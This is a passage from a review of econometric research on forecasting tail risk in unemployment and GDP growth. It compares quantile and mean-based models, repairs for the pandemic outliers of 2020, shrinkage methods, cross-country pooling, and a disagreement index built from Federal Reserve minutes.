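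The linear model's apparent lead over the network at the 95th percentile is mostly due to which network complexity validation happened to select. From 1980 to 1999, a complexity of 0.1 narrowly beat 0.2, with a gain of 21.4% against 21.1%. In the test period, a complexity of 0.2 would have produced a gain of 27.5%, slightly more than the linear model's. A forecaster in 1999 could not have known that, so 16.6% is the correct figure for the network. But the difference between 17% and 28% is not evidence that one type of model is better.

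Chi and colleagues also chart forecasts of unemployment a year ahead and industrial production a month ahead. They describe the same pattern of predictable downside risk but publish no scores for these forecasts.

Nor do they report coverage, so the results establish only half of what makes a quantile forecast informative.

### Is April 2020 in the scores?

April 2020 should dominate the test-period loss at the 95th percentile. A constant forecast of +0.3 points has a loss of about 9.6 that month, which adds 0.032 to the average over the 300 months from January 2000 to December 2024. Its average loss is about 0.02 in both the validation period and the rest of the test period. Including April 2020 should make its test loss more than twice its validation loss.

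Chi and colleagues instead report lower losses in the test than in validation. The loss for their constant falls from 107.8 to 95.6, and the loss at the 90th percentile falls from 89.4 to 79.6. They re-estimate the constant rather than fixing it at +0.3, but a constant of +0.4 leads to the same conclusion. It looks as though April 2020 is missing from the test scores, or some step in preparing the data made its value much smaller.

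Chi and colleagues mention neither. One possible cause is a routine in the code that accompanies their dataset, FRED-MD. The routine treats a value as missing if it is more than ten interquartile ranges from the median. For monthly changes in unemployment, ten interquartile ranges is about 2 percentage points. The rule would remove April's rise of 10.4 points and June's fall of 2.2, but keep May's fall of 1.6.

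If April is indeed missing, the gains in the table describe the rest of the period, including the financial crisis, and they cannot come only from anticipating large rises. Without April, the constant +0.3 line has a total loss of about 7, and a 28% gain would reduce it by almost 2. The other months in which unemployment rose by more than 0.3 points contribute only about 1.6 of that loss. Some of the gain must therefore come from lowering the 95th percentile in calm months, much as calm periods produced many of the gains for forecasts around the professional consensus.

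Including April in full would shrink the percentage gains. If neither model did better than the constant in April, the linear model's gain would fall from 28% to about 12% and the network's from 17% to about 7%.

A model could only have avoided this by forecasting a very high 95th percentile for April, which is hard to reconcile with stable forecasts. Suppose the 95th percentile rises by 0.1 points for each standard deviation of decline in real activity. Ng's real activity factor was 19 standard deviations from its average in March, so the forecast for April would rise by 1.9 points and still be more than 8 points too low. Chi and colleagues do not publish the individual forecasts, but if the forecasts were as stable as they say, April's rise was far above every quantile.

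### Pinball loss against squared loss

The pandemic comparison is a chart of one-month-ahead forecasts that shows the network's quantiles as a shaded band and the squared-loss forecast as a dashed line. Chi and colleagues describe the pinball-loss forecasts after the outbreak as "stable and plausible" and the squared-loss forecasts as "erratic and unstable". They attribute the difference to squared loss magnifying large errors.

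This explanation is reasonable, because pinball loss limits the influence of an extreme outcome on the estimates. But the chart cannot show that the loss function was the cause. The paper gives no scores for the squared-loss forecasts for any period, and no measure of how much each forecast moved.

It is also unclear whether the squared-loss forecasts had a penalty. Chi and colleagues list squared loss alongside the seven quantiles among the settings they tried in validation, with the same range of penalties, which suggests that they trained penalized versions. But they label the dashed line in the chart "OLS", for ordinary least squares, which normally means no penalty, and they don't mention one in the accompanying discussion.

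If the mean forecast line comes from a model with no penalty, the comparison changes both the loss function and the penalty. At the median, the natural counterpart of a mean forecast, the network's complexity is 0.1, while an unpenalized model's is 1 by definition. The unpenalized forecast would move more even with the same loss function and no pandemic.

The network's training may be a third difference. To save time, Chi and colleagues start each month's training from the previous month's weights and make 100 passes through the data, compared with 500 for the first estimate. With so few passes, the weights may not fully adjust to an extreme month. Least squares normally has an exact solution, which responds to new data immediately.

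April 2020 appears to be missing from the scores, which raises a further doubt. If it is also missing from the data used to estimate the models, neither loss function was used to fit the largest outcome on record. The erratic line would then have to come from extreme predictors or noisy coefficients, and pinball loss does little to limit the effect of either.

### The effect of the penalty alone

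Chi and colleagues' results show that pinball loss alone is not enough to keep forecasts steady. Their quantile forecasts were excessively volatile without a penalty, and the losses were much worse than with a penalty. The table shows the linear model's test loss relative to the constant's.

| Quantile | With the penalty chosen in validation | With no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 7% lower | 73% higher |
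| 95th | 28% lower | 28% higher |

Both columns use the same loss function, so the whole difference comes from the penalty. At the median, loss was 13% higher than the constant's for the unpenalized linear model and 50% higher for the unpenalized network.

Mean forecasts have the same weakness. In *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026) start with a simple model for each of four US series, including the unemployment rate, and gradually add predictors without a penalty. The mean squared error rises sharply as the number of coefficients approaches the number of observations, then falls again once coefficients outnumber observations. It falls because the estimates are then the smallest coefficients that fit the data perfectly, which works like a very weak ridge penalty.

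Chi and colleagues' data are well short of that danger point by 2020, with 130 predictors and about 720 months. For least squares with independent, normally distributed observations, noise in the coefficients adds

σ² × N / (T − N − 1)

to the variance of the forecast error, where σ² is the variance of the shocks, N the number of predictors and T the number of months. In January 1980, this would have been about 1.2σ², which more than doubles the error variance. By March 2020, it would have been only 0.22σ².

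But that figure assumes typical predictor values. The forecast's noise variance grows with the square of the predictors, so if all of them were ten times their usual size, it would rise a hundredfold to 22σ². The forecast would then typically be wrong by nearly five times the size of an ordinary shock, even without any effect of April's outcome on the coefficients. An unpenalized mean forecast could therefore have become erratic in the spring of 2020 just because its inputs were extreme, and an unpenalized median forecast would have had much the same problem.

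The loss function probably still matters. In the one-predictor example, April's data multiplied the penalized least-squares slope several times but could barely move the penalized median slope. A penalized mean forecast would therefore probably have been steadier than the dashed line but less steady than the median forecast. The chart does not show how much less steady it would have been than the median.

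### Other evidence on quantile and mean forecasts

No other study in this literature cleanly compares penalized median and mean forecasts of unemployment after 2020. Botelho and colleagues come closest by comparing quantile regression with VARs, but their losses are averaged over the pandemic and two decades of other data, and they measure accuracy rather than stability.

*Specification choices in quantile regression for empirical macroeconomics* provides better evidence on the penalty. It compares several kinds of quantile regression for forecasting quarterly changes in US unemployment, using interest-rate spreads, credit growth, inflation and the unemployment rate as predictors. The forecasts start in 1985, and the main scores stop in 2019. Shrinkage generally made the forecasts more accurate than ordinary quantile regression. The best method for unemployment combines the predictors into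 one factor, chosen to predict the quantile being forecast. It reduced the upper-tail loss by up to 40% for forecasts a year ahead.

Extending the evaluation to 2021 left most of the rankings unchanged, and the one-factor method remained the most accurate for unemployment throughout. Relative accuracy usually shifted more around the 2007–09 recession than around the pandemic. These results suggest that shrinkage continued to help quantile forecasts after the shock. The study includes no mean forecast, so it does not show whether quantile forecasts were steadier than mean forecasts.

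The same study is a warning against treating a good score as proof of stability. The one-factor method's tail forecasts for unemployment three years ahead were very volatile, and the study suggests that the scores may hide some of the method's problems.

Results for GDP growth also show that quantile forecasts do not always remain steady. The pandemic made the linear quantile models that Kobayashi and colleagues tested perform less consistently, perhaps because drifting coefficients made those models more sensitive to recent data. Some of the tree model's forecasts of the 10th percentile were much higher than the other models', and their uncertainty ranges stayed wide long after the first shock.

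Stability can also be a disadvantage. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* builds its bands from quantiles of past forecast errors, which respond slowly to a few large new errors. That was a weakness for inflation after 2022, when the bands were already narrow and errors had grown. From 2020 to 2023, coverage was below the stated rate for all the methods the paper compares, including the mean-based ones. A slow response is useful if a shock is brief, as the jump in unemployment was, but harmful if the economy stays riskier for years.

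Forecasters can also estimate the mean from quantiles. *Modeling the distribution of key economic indicators in a data-rich environment* finds that combining forecasts of several quantiles improves estimates of the conditional mean. In its best forecasts, the improvement comes from the lower and middle parts of the distribution. A mean forecast therefore does not have to be fitted by squared loss, so comparing pinball loss with squared loss is not quite the same as comparing quantile forecasts with mean forecasts.

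### Scores that would settle the question

The missing experiment would compare linear median and mean forecasts from the same 130 predictors, each with and without a ridge penalty. The forecaster would choose both penalties using 1980–1999 data and solve every model fully each month. If the penalized mean stayed steady after April 2020, the penalty would explain most of the difference in Chi and colleagues' chart. If it became erratic while the penalized median did not, the loss function would explain most of the difference.

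*Monitoring multicountry macroeconomic risk* (2023) uses a similar principle for tail forecasts. It compares a quantile version of a factor-based VAR with an ordinary version and scores both by pinball loss at one to 24 months ahead. For point forecasts of unemployment, the comparison should use both absolute and squared errors, because the median minimizes expected absolute error and the mean minimizes expected squared error.

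Stability should be measured separately, for example by dividing the average monthly change in each forecast after March 2020 by its average monthly change in the previous decade. Running each model with its coefficients frozen at their February 2020 values would show how much of the instability comes from extreme inputs.

To judge whether the quantiles stayed informative, researchers should report scores separately for April 2020, the months after it, and all other months. *The bewildering effects of COVID-19 and other recessions on forecast accuracy measurements* argues that researchers can compare models reliably only by examining recessions and expansions separately. This is a sensible way to find out when a model forecasts better, but ranking models on recession months alone would reward forecasters who always predict disaster.

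Coverage after the shock will remain uncertain even with full reporting. Outcomes should exceed a correct 95th percentile about three times in the 56 months from May 2020 to December 2024, but any count from one to six would pass Kupiec's test. Unemployment never rose by more than 0.3 points in those months, so a 95th percentile that stayed at or above +0.3 throughout would have had no misses. It would fail the test for being too cautious, even if it was stable.

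## Can mean-based models be made to withstand pandemic data?

Squared loss gives a single extreme month a lot of influence, which may partly explain why Chi and colleagues' mean forecasts became erratic in 2020. Econometricians have since developed several fixes for mean-based models, mostly for VARs. Most of these keep the coefficients close to their pre-pandemic values. They differ more in how much risk the model then predicts for the following months, which is what matters for tail forecasts.

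### How 2020 distorts a VAR

Extreme months affect a VAR's forecasts through its coefficients, its estimated shock variance and the data the forecasts start from. Least-squares coefficients can change a lot, as in the earlier one-predictor rule.

The variance is just as sensitive. The 168 monthly changes in US unemployment before the pandemic have a standard deviation of about 0.17 points, and adding April 2020 alone raises it to 0.82. If the changes were normally distributed around zero, the 95th percentile would rise from +0.3 to +1.3 points. After ten more years of ordinary months, the standard deviation would still be 0.64. A model with a constant variance therefore overstates the risk in normal times for years after one extreme month.

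Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, found that pandemic data distorted a monthly US model of unemployment, employment, consumption and prices. March, April and May 2020 made up less than 1% of the sample, but treating those months as ordinary data made the estimated effects of a shock to unemployment grow explosively instead of fading.

The three months also weakened the model's shrinkage. Lenza and Primiceri let the data determine how strongly to shrink the coefficients, and fitting such extreme values required larger coefficients. A forecaster who chooses a ridge penalty using data from 2020 could have the same problem. Chi and colleagues avoided it by choosing their penalty using data up to 1999.

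### Leaving the months out

The simplest fix is to estimate the model without the worst months. Schorfheide and Song (2024) did this with a VAR of 11 monthly and quarterly US series. They had developed the model before the pandemic and otherwise left it unchanged. Its forecasts were poor in the second quarter of 2020, but afterward they were about as accurate as the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

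The first version of *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (2020) found that coefficients estimated on data up to the end of 2019 gave steadier and more reasonable forecasts than coefficients re-estimated with the latest data. But the outlook was still very pessimistic, because falls in activity last a long time in this model and the forecasts started from the collapse of spring 2020, even though the estimation excluded those months.

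The pandemic months can also enter the estimation as predictors. In a VAR with 13 monthly lags, April 2020 helps to predict every month up to May 2021. If a forecaster drops the spring of 2020 only as outcomes and then adds later data, those months remain in the sample as bad leverage points.

The main drawback of this repair is that the estimated variance excludes the largest shocks on record. Lenza and Primiceri showed this by forecasting consumption, employment and prices, assuming that unemployment would follow the June 2020 consensus of professional forecasters. When they left out the pandemic months, the near-term forecast ranges for consumption were implausibly narrow. The consensus put unemployment at 9% at the end of 2020 and 7% at the end of 2021, but it turned out well below both figures, so there was good reason for wide ranges.

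Lenza and Primiceri concluded in 2020 that disregarding the pandemic data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they softened this to "may underestimate uncertainty".

Cascaldi-Garcia's *Pandemic Priors* proposes a compromise in which each extreme month gets its own dummy variable and a prior controls how much of that month's unusual movements the dummy absorbs. If the dummies absorb everything, the result is the same as dropping the months. In an empirical test, the best setting discounted most, but not all, of the information from the pandemic months.

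### Scaling up the shocks

Lenza and Primiceri keep the pandemic months but allow for larger shocks in them:

this month's values = constant + coefficients × past values + s × shock.

The scale factor s is 1 before March 2020. It has separate values for March, April and May, and k months after May it is

s = 1 + (May's s − 1) × ρ^k,

where ρ (rho) sets how slowly the extra volatility fades.

The estimates of s are around 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. Dividing each month's outcomes and predictors by its s gives an ordinary regression. April's 10.4-point rise in unemployment becomes 0.15, a normal monthly change. In least squares, April then counts about 1/4,900 as much as an ordinary month.

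This also deals with extreme predictors. With these values of s, adding April and May to the data would change the one-predictor rule's least-squares slope from 0.3 to 0.28, instead of to −0.05. In Lenza and Primiceri's VAR, the estimated effects of an unemployment shock were very similar to those from data ending in February 2020.

The coefficients are therefore almost the same as if the pandemic months had been dropped, but the forecast ranges are wider. Lenza and Primiceri's central assumption is that ρ is 0.8, so the extra volatility shrinks by 20% a month. Shocks would then be about five times their normal size in December 2020 and more than twice their normal size in May 2021. These figures come entirely from the assumption, because the data ended in May 2020. The method also scales volatility by the same factor, s, for every variable, as if shocks to prices had grown as much as shocks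 to employment, which the two economists call an approximation.

### Outliers that pass quickly

A forecaster can use this method only after learning that a month is abnormal. Stochastic volatility models don't require the forecaster to identify abnormal months, but Lenza and Primiceri point out that they infer from past data how quickly volatility can change. If volatility has never more than tripled in a month, the model will handle a seventyfold jump poorly.

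The other weakness is that volatility fades slowly once it has risen. If the standard deviation of shocks jumps from 1 to 10 and the logarithm of volatility then falls by 5% a month, the standard deviation is still 3.5 after one year and 2.0 after two. This persistence caused the implausible growth forecast that Caldara, Scotti and Zhong's model produced in July 2020.

*Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) uses a model that combines persistent changes in volatility with short-lived outliers. The model can treat an extreme month as a one-off, so its forecast distribution need not stay wide afterwards. Its density forecasts were much less sensitive to extreme data than those of standard Bayesian VARs. It fitted the pandemic period best, and in historical forecasting it did at least as well as a model with ordinary stochastic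 volatility.

In the first version of their study, Carriero and colleagues (2021) also tried treating outliers as missing data. This produced very narrow forecast distributions because the approach does not account for uncertainty about when outliers occur.

A forecaster can use an outlier component to allow for another shock like that of April 2020 without raising unemployment-at-risk much, because a rare disaster barely moves the 95th percentile.

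*Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks* (Huber and Koop, 2023) makes fewer assumptions about the distribution of the shocks. In its VAR, part of each quarter's shock comes from one of several normal distributions, and the data determine how many there are. Because the draws are independent over time, an extreme quarter does not make the next one more likely to be extreme. A separate stochastic volatility component can capture gradual changes in volatility.

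In US data from 1960 to early 2022, the model found four distributions with 95% probability. One covers most ordinary quarters, another covers volatile periods such as the financial crisis, and the other two appear only in the pandemic.

### COVID as a separate shock

Ng treats the pandemic as a health shock, not an unusually large economic one. A VAR with two economic variables then has three sources of shocks in 2020. To account for the third, Ng adds current and past monthly growth in COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions or deaths. These indicators are zero before March 2020.

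Ng added COVID-19 indicators, such as case growth, to a VAR of US unemployment and industrial production. Without the indicators, data from 2020 changed the size and shape of the responses to an unemployment shock. With case growth included, the responses were very similar to the pre-pandemic ones. The estimated unemployment shock for April 2020 fell from 9.6 to 0.25, because the model attributed almost all of it to the virus. But a specification that left out the initial jump in cases raised the estimate to 19.6, so the result depends on how the indicators enter the model.

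Such spiky indicators also fall outside standard regression theory. *Time Series Estimation of the Dynamic Effects of Disaster-Type Shocks* (Davis and Ng, 2022) shows that least squares can still work when one shock has infinite variance, provided the shock's effect on the economic variables is suitably small relative to its size.

Separating the two shocks makes economic sense because the COVID shock had larger but briefer effects than an ordinary one. But the indicators were non-zero for only ten months of 2020, and a few coefficients can fit a few extreme months very closely. The return to pre-pandemic responses therefore results partly from the model's design, as it does with dummy variables.

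The method is also less useful for forecasting in real time. In April 2020, a forecaster would have had to estimate the effect of growth in cases on the following month's unemployment before seeing May's figure. Longer forecasts also require a forecast of the epidemic.

### A separate branch for the pandemic

A regression tree sorts observations into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether industrial production fell sharply last month, and gives every observation in a group the same forecast. *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* (Huber, Koop and colleagues, 2020) adds up 250 trees for each variable in a VAR and uses the model to nowcast GDP growth in Germany, Spain, France and Italy.

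A simplified German example shows how a single tree can isolate the pandemic. Adding data from the first half of 2020 created a new branch for six observations, which the economists identify as the pandemic months, and left the rest of the tree unchanged. In a linear model, those six months could have altered the coefficients used in every other month.

Huber and colleagues compared this tree model with a linear VAR in real time, making three nowcasts per quarter for each country. From 2011 to mid-2020, the tree model had the better log score in all 12 comparisons but a smaller typical error in only four. When the test period ended in 2019 instead, its typical error was smaller in ten. For the last German nowcast of each quarter, the typical error over the longer period was 1.6 points for the tree model and 1.0 for the linear VAR.

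The trees therefore improved the estimate of uncertainty more than the point forecast. A branch with few observations gives an uncertain forecast, so the forecast distribution widens when conditions are unfamiliar. The distribution was still usually too narrow. Huber and colleagues calculated a variance that should be 1 if the forecast distributions are correct. For the last nowcast of each quarter, the trees' variance was 5.2 in Germany and 19.8 in Spain, compared with 8.8 and 36.4 for the linear VAR.

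Huber and colleagues also added infections and Google data on people's movements. This raised the log score of the April 2020 nowcast for Germany from −350 to −4, where higher is better. But the nowcast for January, when there were hardly any infections, improved as well. They attribute this partly to the larger model's wider forecast distributions, so not all of the gain comes from information about the virus.

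### Forecasts that adapt after a break

A different approach relies less on stable relationships. In *The value of robust statistical forecasts in the Covid-19 pandemic*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry forecast UK unemployment by averaging three simple extrapolations of recent data. The method dampens trends and does not pull forecasts back to a fixed level, so it can adjust quickly after a sudden shift.

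They compared it with an econometric model in which unemployment depends on its past values, wages and a measure of firms' profitability based on output growth, inflation and interest rates. The table shows average absolute errors in percentage points. The three-month forecasts start in March of each year.

| Months being forecast | Econometric, one month ahead | Adaptive, one month ahead | Econometric, three months ahead | Adaptive, three months ahead |
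|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Up to May 2020 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| June to September 2020 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The econometric model failed in the spring because it predicted a jump in unemployment that did not happen. UK output in April was 28% lower than a year earlier, which would normally have meant heavy job losses. But the government's furlough scheme paid 80% of the wages of workers whose employers could not keep them on, and unemployment stayed low.

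Castle and colleagues' forecasts were at first less accurate with more information. When they replaced the actual profitability figures with extrapolated ones, the one-month error for April fell from 0.82 to 0.25 points, because the extrapolation missed the collapse in output. The errors were larger in May and June, when it missed the rebound.

A dummy for the lockdown months also helped, but only once there was enough data to estimate it. For forecasts made in April, it reduced the average error over the next three months from 0.67 to 0.18 points.

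This is weak evidence that adaptive forecasts can cope with a surge in unemployment. They did best when unemployment barely moved, and one month ahead they were less accurate than the econometric model once unemployment began to rise. US unemployment jumped in April and fell in May, so an extrapolation would have missed the April rise and might then have predicted another for May. The comparison also covers only nine months and tests point forecasts, not forecasts of the tails.

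### Which repairs work for quantile regression

Forecasters can leave months out of a quantile regression too, but this removes some of the few observations that determine the tail. In 20 years of monthly data, only about 12 outcomes should exceed the 95th percentile, and dropping March and April 2020 would remove two of them. Davis and Ng note that quantile methods already give less weight to extreme values, whereas someone studying disasters wants to learn from them.

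Lenza and Primiceri's scaling also works with pinball loss. Dividing a month's data by s divides its loss by s, so April would count 1/70 as much as an ordinary month. The scaling helps more in May, when April's jump was the predictor. In the median version of the one-predictor rule, May's weight would fall from 10.4 to about 0.5, removing most of the leverage that remains under pinball loss.

The forecaster must then widen the quantiles again while shocks remain large. If the 95th percentile is normally 0.3 points above the median and shocks are five times their usual size, it should be 1.5 points above. As in the VAR, the forecaster also has to forecast s.

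COVID indicators can enter a quantile regression as extra predictors, but ten months of non-zero values are too few to estimate separate effects on the median and the 95th percentile. Trees have a similar problem, since the 95th percentile in a branch with six observations is the largest of the six.

The outlier component of a stochastic volatility model describes the whole distribution of the shocks, so it has no direct equivalent in quantile regression. Pinball loss also makes such a component less necessary.

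None of these estimation repairs prevents an extreme input from distorting the next forecast.

### A fair comparison

A fair comparison of quantile and mean-based forecasts would need the same predictors and data vintages for both, and equivalent treatment of the pandemic months. The mean-based model should allow for both a changing variance and outliers.

None of the studies discussed here does all of this for unemployment. Marcellino and colleagues' weekly estimates come close for GDP growth, but no approach was clearly best.

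Huber and Koop provide useful benchmarks for unemployment, though they do not test quantile regression. The table shows pinball loss from 1977 to early 2022 relative to a large VAR with normal shocks, where lower is better. All the models, including this VAR, have stochastic volatility.

| Forecast | Small VAR, normal shocks | Small VAR, flexible shocks | Medium VAR, normal shocks | Medium VAR, flexible shocks |
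|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile of GDP growth, one quarter ahead | 0.928 | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.941 |
| 10th percentile of GDP growth, one year ahead | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.861 | 0.888 |
| 90th percentile of unemployment, one quarter ahead | 1.035 | 0.966 | 1.002 | 1.148 |
| 90th percentile of unemployment, one year ahead | 1.036 | 0.955 | 1.017 | 1.208 |

Flexible shocks improved all four tail forecasts in the small VAR and worsened all four in the medium one. The log score gives a different ranking. For unemployment one quarter ahead, flexible shocks raised the medium VAR's average log score by 1.24, a very large improvement, but increased its loss at the 90th percentile by 15%. The log score heavily rewards allowing for outcomes as extreme as those of 2020, even if the 90th percentile is wrong in other quarters. Researchers who add quantile regression to such a test should include both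 versions of the VAR and choose between them by their loss at the quantile of interest.

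## Do more data and machine learning improve tail forecasts?

Adding variables to a model does not reliably improve its tail forecasts. When Huber and Koop tested VARs with flexible shocks, the medium-sized model's loss was 19% higher than the small model's for the 90th percentile of unemployment one quarter ahead. Extra data help more when the forecaster condenses them into a single number. Pooling data from many countries may also help, although the largest reported gain is measured against a weak benchmark. Text has so far added information mainly about the centre of the distribution, or about quarters outside recessions.

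### Few outcomes and many coefficients

Suppose a forecaster uses 160 quarters of data to relate the 5th percentile of growth to 29 predictors. With the intercept, the model has 30 coefficients. Barring ties, its fitted forecasts match 30 outcomes exactly, and at most eight outcomes are lower than their forecasts. These are too few bad quarters to estimate 30 coefficients reliably. If the forecaster modeled the median with the same predictors, at least 50 outcomes would lie on each side of their forecasts.

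Under the rule of thumb mentioned earlier, ordinary quantile regression needs at least 15 to 20 tail observations per coefficient. Here the ratio is 0.27, and it would be only 2.7 in a model with three coefficients. But *Specification choices in quantile regression for empirical macroeconomics*, a Cleveland Fed study, found that a specialized method produced forecasts very similar to those of ordinary quantile regression.

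The shortage also makes it hard to choose a penalty. A forecaster who compares penalties over 20 years of quarterly data has only about four outcomes below the 5th percentile to go by.

### Penalties, averages and factors

The Cleveland Fed study compares several remedies using quarterly US data. One is the ridge penalty, set to the strength that would have given the lowest loss up to the forecast date. Another fits a small quantile regression for each predictor and averages the forecasts. A Bayesian version pulls the coefficients towards zero with a fixed strength.

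The one-factor method, partial quantile regression, first estimates a separate slope for each predictor at the chosen quantile of the outcome. It then combines the predictors into one factor, giving more weight to those with larger slopes, so the factor for the 5th percentile can differ from the factor for the median. An ordinary common factor instead summarizes how the predictors move together, whether or not those movements help forecast growth.

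The table compares each method's average pinball loss over 1985 to 2019 with that of ordinary quantile regression. For growth, ordinary quantile regression uses only past growth and the NFCI, while the other methods use past growth and 28 indicators. For unemployment and inflation, all the methods use the same few predictors.

| Forecast | Quantile | Ridge | Average of small models | One factor | Bayesian shrinkage |
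|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, one quarter ahead | 5th | +3% | −8% | −26% | −9% |
| | Median | −11% | −5% | −1% | −4% |
| | 95th | −12% | −21% | −8% | −29% |
| Growth, one year ahead | 5th | +13% | +2% | −30% | −3% |
| | Median | −12% | −12% | −1% | −6% |
| | 95th | +9% | −7% | +7% | −18% |
| Unemployment, one quarter ahead | Median | −3% | −2% | −8% | −7% |
| | 95th | +13% | −4% | −2% | −10% |
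| Unemployment, one year ahead | Median | −13% | −5% | −13% | −9% |
| | 95th | −20% | −8% | −48% | −25% |
| Inflation, one year ahead | 5th | +18% | −14% | +42% | −9% |
| | Median | −31% | −28% | −23% | −16% |
| | 95th | −26% | −16% | −24% | −17% |

The one-factor method did best in the tails that represent downside risk, which are low growth and high unemployment. It reduced the loss at the 5th percentile of growth by more than a quarter but made almost no difference at the median. For unemployment a year ahead, it reduced the loss at the 95th percentile by 48% according to the study's table of scores, although the text gives 40% as the largest gain in that tail. These tail gains are significant at the 5% level, except the gain for growth a year ahead, which is significant at the 10% level.

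More data did help this method forecast growth. With eight indicators instead of 28, it reduced the loss at the 5th percentile by only 12% one quarter ahead and 22% a year ahead.

For growth, ridge had the opposite pattern, improving forecasts of the median but worsening those of the 5th percentile. When the NFCI was the only predictor besides past growth, ridge again reduced the loss at the median, by 8% at both horizons, but raised it at the 5th percentile by 6% one quarter ahead and 11% a year ahead. Financial conditions are most informative about the lower tail, so shrinking their coefficient probably discards useful information there but removes mostly noise at the median.

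No method is best everywhere. The one-factor method was 42% worse than ordinary quantile regression at the 5th percentile of inflation. Bayesian shrinkage rarely had the largest gain, but it was the only one of the four methods to improve on the benchmark in every row. More elaborate versions, which estimated the strength of the shrinkage or shrank weak predictors more than strong ones, were generally no better.

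These figures also involve some luck. The best result in each row probably overstates that method's advantage, because only about seven of the 140 quarters should fall below a 5th percentile and the study compares six alternatives at 11 quantiles. Fit to past data was a poor guide to which predictors would help. Most unemployment predictors had clearly significant coefficients in the full sample, but few improved tail forecasts a year ahead when the study tested them one at a time.

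The gains do not depend on the pandemic, because these scores end in 2019.

### Pooling countries

Another remedy for a shortage of bad quarters is to add data from other countries. A single country with 82 quarters of data has about four outcomes below the 5th percentile, while 33 such countries together have about 135. These outcomes are far from independent, since recessions often hit many countries at once, but they still contain more information than four outcomes from one country.

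Huber, Poon and Zhu (2026), in *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk*, apply this idea to quarterly GDP growth in 33 countries from 1979 to 2023. Their model is

quantile of growth = country's intercept + common factor + country's slopes × predictors.

The predictors are current growth, inflation, the change in the real exchange rate and four measures of unusual temperatures. The model pulls each country's coefficients towards the average across countries. It also keeps the coefficients similar at neighbouring quantiles, which makes the estimated quantiles less likely to cross. The common factor moves every quantile in every country by the same amount and depends on its own past value, oil prices and a global interest rate.

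The benchmark is a separate quantile regression for each country, with the same predictors as the panel model but no common factor. Both models include the temperature measures, so the comparison does not test whether climate data improve the forecasts. The table shows how much the panel model changed the loss for forecasts one quarter ahead from 2000 to 2023.

| | 1st percentile | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Average, 1st to 10th |
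|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 33 countries | −51% | −32% | −26% | −34% |
| United States | −68% | −9% | −18% | −24% |
| Canada | −83% | +33% | +7% | −2% |
| Australia | +105% | −16% | −10% | −5% |

Huber and colleagues score only the lower tail of the distribution, so the average gain of 34% applies only there. Every country has at least a small average gain across the ten percentiles, but the gains at individual percentiles vary widely.

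Most of the improvement seems to come from the common factor. Including it reduced the loss by about 30% compared with a panel model without it. Pooling the coefficients without the factor would then improve on separate regressions by only about 5%. This split is rough because the figures are averages of ratios.

The benchmark is also weak. It has eight coefficients for each country and no shrinkage, and the first forecasts use only 82 quarters of data. Fewer than one of those quarters should fall below the 1st percentile. A single-country model with shrinkage or a factor chosen for the tail would be a harder test, and would show how much of the gain comes from foreign data.

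The scores include 2020, and none of the study's robustness checks drops that year. The US figures suggest that dropping it would matter a lot. Suppose the panel model put the 1st percentile of US growth at −10% for the second quarter of 2020, when growth was about −38% on the log scale used here. Its loss for that quarter alone would be 27. Since its total loss was 32% of the benchmark's, the benchmark's total would have to be at least 85. For the benchmark's loss to be that large in the same quarter, its 1st percentile would have to be +48%.

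Unless the panel model predicted much of the collapse, the separate regression must have produced some wildly wrong forecasts, possibly later, when the growth rates of 2020 entered the model as predictors. The argument is even stronger for Spain, the United Kingdom, France and Mexico, where the panel model reduced the loss at the 1st percentile by 90% or more. The improvement at the 1st percentile is therefore better evidence that pooling prevents absurd forecasts than that it gives early warning.

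*Monitoring multicountry macroeconomic risk* pools data from 11 economies by extracting common factors from the quantiles of their macroeconomic series. Its short-run tail forecasts were more accurate than those of an ordinary factor-based VAR and of quantile regressions that treated each series separately. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that sharing information across countries helped in their 18-country test.

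### Disagreement in the Federal Reserve's minutes

*Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026) tests whether the minutes of the Federal Reserve's policy committee contain information about growth that is missing from 123 economic and financial series. Its benchmark is the linear version of Chi and colleagues' method, a quantile regression with a ridge penalty.

Tsang and Yang developed the main text measure, the Hidden Dissent index. They trained a neural network to recognize the language of formal dissents, then used it to score the minutes for disagreement that members did not express in their votes. The committee publishes its minutes three weeks after each meeting, so a forecaster could have used them at the time.

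Ortiz and Rodrigo forecast average growth over the next four quarters, for 70 overlapping periods ending between late 2008 and early 2026. The table shows how the loss changes when they add the index or, for comparison, the NFCI.

| Quantiles | Disagreement added to 123 series | Disagreement added to 123 series and the NFCI | NFCI added to 123 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th to 25th | 0.0% | −4.5% | −16.1% |
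| 30th to 70th | −5.6% | −8.3% | +3.9% |
| 75th to 95th | −4.3% | −1.1% | +2.7% |
| All 19 | −4.1% | −5.9% | −0.7% |

Disagreement mostly improves forecasts of the centre of the distribution. Once the NFCI is in the model, adding disagreement also improves forecasts of the lower quantiles, mainly at the 20th and 25th percentiles, but it raises the loss at the 5th percentile by 1.3%. The NFCI improves forecasts of the lower quantiles and worsens the rest, as in the growth-at-risk studies, even though the 123 series already include many financial variables.

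The index improves forecasts of the centre of the distribution because it seems to indicate the direction in which other forecasts will be wrong. Professional forecasters' consensus was on average 0.7 percentage points too high when disagreement was below its median and 0.5 points too low when disagreement was above it. Such a signal shifts the whole distribution up or down but contains little information about how bad the worst outcomes could be.

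The overall gains remain without the three pandemic quarters, at 4.0% and 6.1%. The gains are no larger in crises than in ordinary quarters, although Ortiz and Rodrigo had predicted that they would be. They fixed that prediction, the main tests and the penalties before producing any forecasts, which makes it less likely that they found the result by trying many versions. Using the data available at each forecast date reduces the overall gain only slightly, from 4.1% to 3.8%.

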